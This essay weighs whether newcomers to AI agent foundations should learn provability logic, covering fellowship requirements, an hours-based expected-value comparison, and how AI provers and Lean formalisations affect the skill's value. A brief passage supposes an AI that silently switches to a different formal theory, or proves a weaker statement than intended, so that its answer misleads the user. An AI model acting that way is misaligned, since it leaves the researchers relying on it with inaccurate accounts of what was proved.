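Dovetail (2026), the agent foundations group that Altair helps to lead, offered a ten-week fellowship to people ready for research at the level of graduate mathematics. It required no other knowledge, on the grounds that nobody is an expert in agent foundations. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, selects people for its courses by "estimated mathematical strength" (*Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*). A MATS stream on heuristic arguments, which estimate mathematical quantities without a full proof, asked for the background of a strong undergraduate in mathematics, physics or computer science. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other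 fields into AI safety, aimed its 2025 fellowship mainly at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, including people who study complex behaviour in nature and society.

Some mentors ask for particular subjects. According to MATS's *Agent foundations* page, Kosoy wanted applicants to the 2024 stream to have a background in the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis. Type theory and category theory were listed as a bonus, but provability logic was not listed.

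Demski's MATS page for applicants shows how quickly such preferences can change. The older of the two 2026 versions ranked updateless decision theory above logical induction. The newer version drops updateless decision theory from the qualifications sought and adds natural latents and condensation as useful extras, but the essential requirements are the same. An applicant who had spent months on updateless decision theory to suit the older version would have lost part of that advantage, but practice with proofs would have remained just as useful.

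One programme, the Moonshot Alignment Program, does ask for logic. Its *What are the tracks about* lists propositional logic for the theoretical agent foundations track and formal logic for the applied one. But a first logic course covers propositional logic, and provability is not listed for either track.

Some of the older questions still appear in recent topic lists. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025), a six-week programme run with Iliad, offered 35 project areas, including "Tiling, Delegation, Reflection". That area lacked the asterisk given to better-developed ones, so a resident who chose it would have had to work out much of the direction. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* lists decision theory and logical induction among the topics of a five-day conference in March 2026, alongside learning theory, causality and abstractions.

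Entry requirements are only a minimum, so they don't show that extra knowledge is useless. Provability logic could also help an applicant indirectly. For its 2026 theory track, MATS wanted fluency in formal reasoning, such as proofs, probability, type theory, dynamical systems or anything analogous. It cared less about applicants' backgrounds than about whether they had shown they could do hard formal work, ideally in writing that others could read. A good paper on bounded modal agents would meet that standard, as would a good paper on many other subjects, but 80 hours of reading without writing anything would not.

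### What else the hours could buy

Demski's tiling project is the closest available comparison, because it concerns a problem once studied mainly through provability logic. It ran through AI Safety Camp (2024), an online programme in which teams work on selected projects. The expected commitment was 10 hours a week from 11 January to 27 April 2025, or about 150 hours in total, which is less than twice the estimate for the Oxford course. According to *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations*, four students took part, and most of the group planned to keep meeting weekly. Two of the students, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-authored *Understanding Trust* with Demski, which contains the tiling theorems described earlier.

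Few newcomers can count on such a result, since the people who achieved it had a mentor with unpublished ideas to share and may have worked far more than 10 hours a week. But the case shows that people can contribute to tiling without first spending a year on its older methods.

Dovetail (2025) listed several smaller projects that someone could try alone. One was to write an explanation of Brudno's theorem, which connects the entropy of a dynamical system with the complexity of the paths it follows. Another was to take a theorem about how far a controller can reduce a system's entropy and extend it to several time steps. A third was to review when utility functions and the rewards used in reinforcement learning are compatible. Any of these would teach the student mathematics that current programmes use and produce something to show a mentor.

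Courses are another option. In 2026, Iliad ran a month-long introduction to technical alignment and paid for travel and housing. The course covered learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations and methods for overseeing AI. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* offered newcomers a month near Prague to understand large parts of the problem in depth. Dovetail estimates that its fellows need about six weeks to learn enough of the field's concepts to see how they relate to the research problems.

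Studying provability logic in specialist depth competes for time with larger commitments, such as mentored research. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a 12-week programme at 40 hours a week, or 480 hours of research with a mentor, though newcomers have to be accepted first. Dovetail's 2026 fellowship paid £30 an hour, so a fellow who took 80 unpaid hours off to study GL would give up £2,400, as well as the research they could have done in that time.

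### A worked comparison

Suppose a newcomer who has not yet chosen a research programme is deciding whether to learn provability logic well enough to use it. We can measure what they would gain and lose in hours of useful research. The numbers below are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

- Working command takes 80 hours, whether the newcomer studies now or later.
- The chance that a future problem needs it is 10%.
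- If a problem does need it, having it is worth 400 hours.
- Studying now also brings 20 hours' worth of benefit to other work, through practice with proofs and self-reference.
- Stopping to learn it in the middle of a project costs a further 20 hours in delay.

Studying now takes a newcomer 80 hours. It offers a 10% chance of gaining 400 hours, plus a 20-hour benefit to their other work, so its expected value is 0.1 × 400 + 20 − 80 = −20 hours.

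Someone who waits spends the 80 hours only if the need arises. If it does, and they notice that the problem calls for provability logic, they gain 400 − 80 − 20 = 300 hours. Suppose someone at the concept level notices 90% of the time, and someone who has never heard of Löb's theorem notices 20% of the time, usually because a colleague points it out. Reaching the concept level takes 8 hours.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value in hours |
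|---|---|---|
| Learn working command now | 0.1 × 400 + 20 − 80 | −20 |
| Learn the concepts now, and the rest if a problem needs it | 0.1 × 0.9 × 300 − 8 | +19 |
| Learn nothing now, and working command if someone points out the need | 0.1 × 0.2 × 300 | +6 |

Waiting is better because studying GL now is certain to take time, and someone who waits to learn it until they need it will probably never have to spend that time. The case for waiting is even stronger because people forget what they don't use. Someone who studies GL now and first needs it in four years will have to relearn part of it, and the calculation doesn't include that extra time.

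The concept level is different because it makes little sense to put it off until a problem calls for it, when a person needs the concepts to recognise the problem. Someone who has never met Löb's theorem may see two programs that each wait for a proof about the other, conclude that both will defect, and move on without looking anything up. In the example, 8 hours of study raise the value of waiting from 6 hours to 27, which leaves 19 after subtracting the study time. That holds even if the concepts don't help with any other work.

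The decision depends most on the chance of needing the logic, which depends largely on the newcomer's choice of programme. Gaining a working command of it now becomes the best choice once that chance passes 40%. None of the programmes in the earlier table requires the logic, so even 10% may be too high an estimate for someone joining one of those. The chance is close to 100% for someone who has decided to work on proof-based agents in open-source game theory, because their problem already requires the logic. Studying now is then worth 400 + 20 − 80 = 340 hours, against 262 for learning only the concepts first.

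The result could also change if studying the logic helps with other work. If the chance of needing the logic is 10%, studying it now would have to provide about 59 hours of benefit elsewhere to match the second choice. The studies of students described earlier give little reason to expect that much from logic in particular. Studying now might still match the second choice for someone who would otherwise spend those hours watching television, because the alternative is worth less, or for someone who learns to write proofs by studying GL, because the study is worth more.

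Waiting to learn provability logic until a project requires it works less well for specialist depth, because 500 hours is too long to pause a project. Someone who wants to extend GL has to commit in advance, much as they would to a doctorate, and should do so because they want to work on those problems, not just in case one comes up.

### Short timelines and rare skills

One objection to waiting is that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, a researcher who turns out to need provability logic may not have time to learn it then. If the delay wastes 200 hours instead of 20 and the other numbers stay the same, learning the concepts first is worth only about 3 hours, and studying everything now becomes the best choice once the chance of needing it passes about 18%.

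But short timelines also reduce the benefit of learning the logic. A researcher with three years left will meet fewer problems than one with thirty, and a theorem needs time to influence how anyone builds AI. If the gain also falls from 400 hours to 200, learning the logic in the middle of a project takes more time than it saves. Studying it now is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it is above 30%. Someone who expects little time is therefore better off deciding quickly which problem to work on and learning what it requires than preparing for several that may never come up.

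The same worry applies to all theoretical research. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski suggests that so few people work on tiling partly because of timelines, since its results are still far from practical advice. Anyone who finds that convincing should also doubt the alternatives in this section, including a fellowship on natural latents. Short timelines are more a reason to compare agent foundations with other kinds of work than to prefer one branch of its mathematics to another.

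A better argument for depth is that rare skills can be worth more. When hundreds of applicants know probability and almost none know provability logic, one more who knows probability may add little, but one who knows provability logic may solve a problem that would otherwise wait for years. For example, it took four years for a team to settle two of Critch, Dennis and Russell's ten problems. Rarity would raise the 400-hour gain in the calculation, but at a 10% chance of need, that gain would have to reach about 4,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, before learning working command now beat learning the concepts first.

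A result that nobody else would have found could bring a gain that large. But a skill can also be rare because few people need it, so the calculation should count only problems whose solution would matter to someone. And if one member of a group can do the proofs, the others only need to know enough to bring that person the right questions.

Some newcomers do have a sunk cost, such as a logician who learned GL during a doctorate and now wants to work on AI safety. They shouldn't choose a research problem just to justify the time they spent on GL, but the knowledge is still useful. The logician can start on open-source game theory without the 80 hours of study that anyone else would need, and may be one of the few people for whom that subject is the quickest way into the field.

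## Does AI that proves theorems make the training obsolete?

By late 2026, researchers no longer had to work out derivations by hand, because AI systems had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

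Both proofs have versions in Lean. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Systems that can produce such proofs should have little trouble with a ten-line derivation in GL.

### Computers could already decide GL

Answering routine questions in GL never required modern AI. GL is decidable, so an ordinary program can determine whether GL proves a given formula. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) describe one such program, built in the proof assistant HOL Light, in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*. It either proves the formula or gives the information needed to build a tree where the formula is false.

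The program sets the formula to false at some point x of a tree and derives the consequences. If □A is false at x, then A is false at some point y above x. Because the tree is finite, we can choose y so that A is true at every point above it, which makes □A true at y.

For example, if Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, is false at x, then □(□A → A) is true there and □A is false. At the chosen point y, A is false and □A is true. But □A → A is also true at y, so A is true at y, which is a contradiction. GL therefore proves the axiom. For □p → p to be false at x, □p must be true there and p must be false. A tree with x as its only point can meet both conditions, so GL does not prove this formula.

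A program that searched every possible tree could need exponentially more memory as formulas got longer. Maggesi and Perini Brogi avoid this approach because methods exist that need only a polynomial amount. Matches between modal agents are even easier to compute, because a program like Barasz and Herreshoff's only has to fill in a table of worlds. So doing such calculations quickly was never a good reason to learn the logic.

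These methods work only for a narrow range of questions. Arbital's *Provability logic* explains that GL is decidable because it deals with a restricted set of sentences, and that provability logic with quantifiers is undecidable. The condition for trusting a successor has a quantifier, because it covers every action the successor might take. GL also can't express the length of a proof, which determines the outcome of many matches between programs with limited proof searches. For those questions, a person or a modern AI system has to find the proof.

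### Solovay's theorem in Lean

Computers have also checked the main theorems about GL. Saitou and Noguchi's *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes Lean proofs of both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, the fixed-point theorem and Solovay's theorem. Earlier projects had covered GL's trees, but Saitou and Noguchi know of none that had covered Solovay's theorem, which connects GL to arithmetic. They finished the incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025 without AI-generated code, though AI helped with some of their later proofs. Anyone can download the code as a Lean package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*.

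The work required more than copying out a textbook. Proving the second incompleteness theorem requires showing that certain statements about provability in arithmetic are themselves provable in arithmetic. Writing those proofs out in full would have meant working with a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi instead showed that the required statements are true in every model of the theory. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, then guarantees that the theory proves them.

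The Lean formalization still has gaps. Lean can calculate the fixed point of a modal formula from a suitable derivation, but someone has to enter the derivation by hand. The formalization also doesn't yet include a finished proof of the uniform version of Solovay's theorem, which provides a single choice of arithmetical sentences that works for every formula.

### A pipeline for cooperation proofs

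AI can now write proofs about the programs that made this logic useful to agent foundations. Levine credits Duclaux and colleagues with an automated pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes such a pipeline. A user explains a strategy in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into a theorem about how the program plays, with a proof that Lean checks.

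The researchers started with nine programs, which make 45 pairs if each program also plays itself. They proved the outcomes by hand, and the pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 again on its own. This is strong evidence that AI can do the routine work, but people had already found the answers and decided what the theorems should state.

The larger project by Duclaux and colleagues divided the work similarly. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 11,000 theorems and lemmas in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure. The agents also built on Saitou and Noguchi's library. Lean checks every proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it.

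People without a working command of GL can't check a derivation themselves, so they could easily have accepted a wrong proof from an AI. Now they can also ask for a Lean version. Lean would have rejected any proof of the mistaken claim about DIMCID.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement is the one the user needed. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. He attributes this to a gap in the definition of the tool's task. More computing power or a stricter proof checker would not close that gap.

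Provability logic offers many chances to make this mistake. Suppose a researcher wants an agent that reasons in PA to trust its own safety proofs, and asks an AI to prove that this trust is justified. The AI returns a Lean proof of:

- for every action b, if PA ⊢ Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.

The theorem is correct, and Lean can prove it because Lean's own logic is stronger than PA. But the agent has only PA, so it needs:

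- for every action b, PA ⊢ □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

By Löb's theorem, this holds only if PA already proves every action safe. Both statements might be translated into English as "if there is a proof that an action is safe, then it is safe", so a researcher who confuses PA ⊢ φ with □φ could believe that the AI had overcome the Löbian obstacle.

A user can also misread a correct answer about GL. PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if □□⊥ is true, and we saw earlier that it defects. But a GL prover returns "no" when asked whether ¬□□⊥ is a theorem, and also when asked about □□⊥. The user might conclude that the match has no definite outcome, when the prover has only shown that PA can't settle it.

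To find out what PrudentBot actually does, we need the logic S, which adds □A → A to GL for every formula A. Solovay proved that S captures the laws of the box that are true of the ordinary numbers, whether or not PA can prove them. Saitou and Noguchi's library includes a way to answer questions about S with a GL prover. For each part of the formula of the form □B, we add the assumption □B → B. Here the assumptions are □□⊥ → □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥. Together they imply ¬□□⊥, so PrudentBot defects. The prover can do this calculation, but the user has to know to ask about S rather than GL.

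Changing the theory can also change the answer. PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent is a consistent theory if PA is consistent. If the box means provability in this new theory, the theory proves □⊥, and therefore □φ for every φ. So □p ∨ □¬p, which GL does not prove, becomes a general law. An AI that switched to this theory without saying so could give a valid proof that is useless to someone asking about PA.

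Smaller changes matter as well. Saitou and Noguchi have a version of the second incompleteness theorem for theories whose axioms a program can list, even if no program can recognise them. The proof replaces such a theory T with a theory T′ that proves the same sentences and has axioms that a program can recognise. Their Lean theorem states that T cannot prove the consistency of T′, whereas a reader would expect it to state that T cannot prove its own consistency. Deriving the expected statement requires a proof inside arithmetic that T and T′ prove the same sentences, and Saitou and Noguchi have not yet put that proof into Lean. They explain the difference clearly, but someone who saw only the theorem's name might miss it.

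Good engineering can prevent some of these mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues require every theorem about a match to follow a template and state whether the outcome holds for every search limit or only for large enough ones. They also list the ten definitions that all their results depend on, so a reader can check those instead of all the code. But the reader still has to understand the definitions. For example, Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing "φ has no proof of at most k symbols" with "the system proves that φ has no such proof".

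### Proofs and understanding

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners criticised AI companies for using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that the companies' approach harms mathematics.

The declaration expresses a view about what mathematics is for, and doesn't show that people need to write proofs themselves to understand them. How far it applies to agent foundations depends on the task. An engineer who just wants to know whether two programs cooperate may need only a checked theorem. But researchers in this field are still looking for the right definitions, and for that they often need to know why a proof works. For instance, Payor's lemma looks promising for agents that use probabilities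 because its proof avoids the steps where Löb's proof loses certainty, which researchers couldn't learn just from knowing that Lean accepts both results.

Someone also has to decide which theorems are worth proving. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) shows how quickly worthless theorems multiply. If we start with ten theorems and repeatedly join every pair with "and", after three steps we have around 100 million theorems that are true but not worth reading. By contrast, researchers designed PrudentBot because they thought FairBot was wrong to cooperate with CooperateBot, and no proof search would have produced that judgement.

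AI may take over this part of the work too. Barkeshli and colleagues want an AI mathematician to propose new definitions, pick out its most interesting results and plan a programme of research. The Unique Games proof already shows some inventiveness. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. It would therefore be risky to learn provability logic on the assumption that AI will never have good mathematical taste.

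The need to check statements is likely to last longer, because it doesn't depend on AI being worse than people at mathematics. Even a perfect prover can answer the wrong question if the person asking doesn't notice an ambiguity. A good AI system might point out the ambiguity, but the person would still have to understand the possible meanings to choose between them.

### What each depth loses

No study has measured how AI provers change the value of learning provability logic, so what follows is inference from what the tools can do.

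Working command probably loses the most value. It is mostly writing derivations, finding countermodels and computing what modal agents do, which machines can now do quickly. In the earlier calculation, this would shrink the 400-hour gain from having the skill and strengthen the case for waiting to learn it. The main reason to keep practising by hand is that it may teach people to track what is inside the box and what is outside it. If so, a student might need to work through a few dozen examples, but wouldn't need to become fast.

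Concept-level training probably loses the least value, and may become more useful, because a researcher who gets proofs from an AI will read many more formal statements than one who writes every proof by hand. Most of the mistakes described above come from confusing □φ with φ or with PA ⊢ φ, or from losing track of which theory a proof is in. Someone with concept-level training can catch these mistakes if the statement is short and the AI explains the notation. The question about PrudentBot is harder, because it requires knowing that GL describes what PA proves rather than everything that is true.

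The effect on specialist depth is harder to predict. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can probably prove many new theorems about GL, so skill at finding proofs will be less rare. But specialists also design the systems the theorems are about. For example, Duclaux and colleagues' choice of axioms helped them settle the match between DupocBot and CupodBot. If AI writes the proofs, a specialist who can make such choices can test many more of them.
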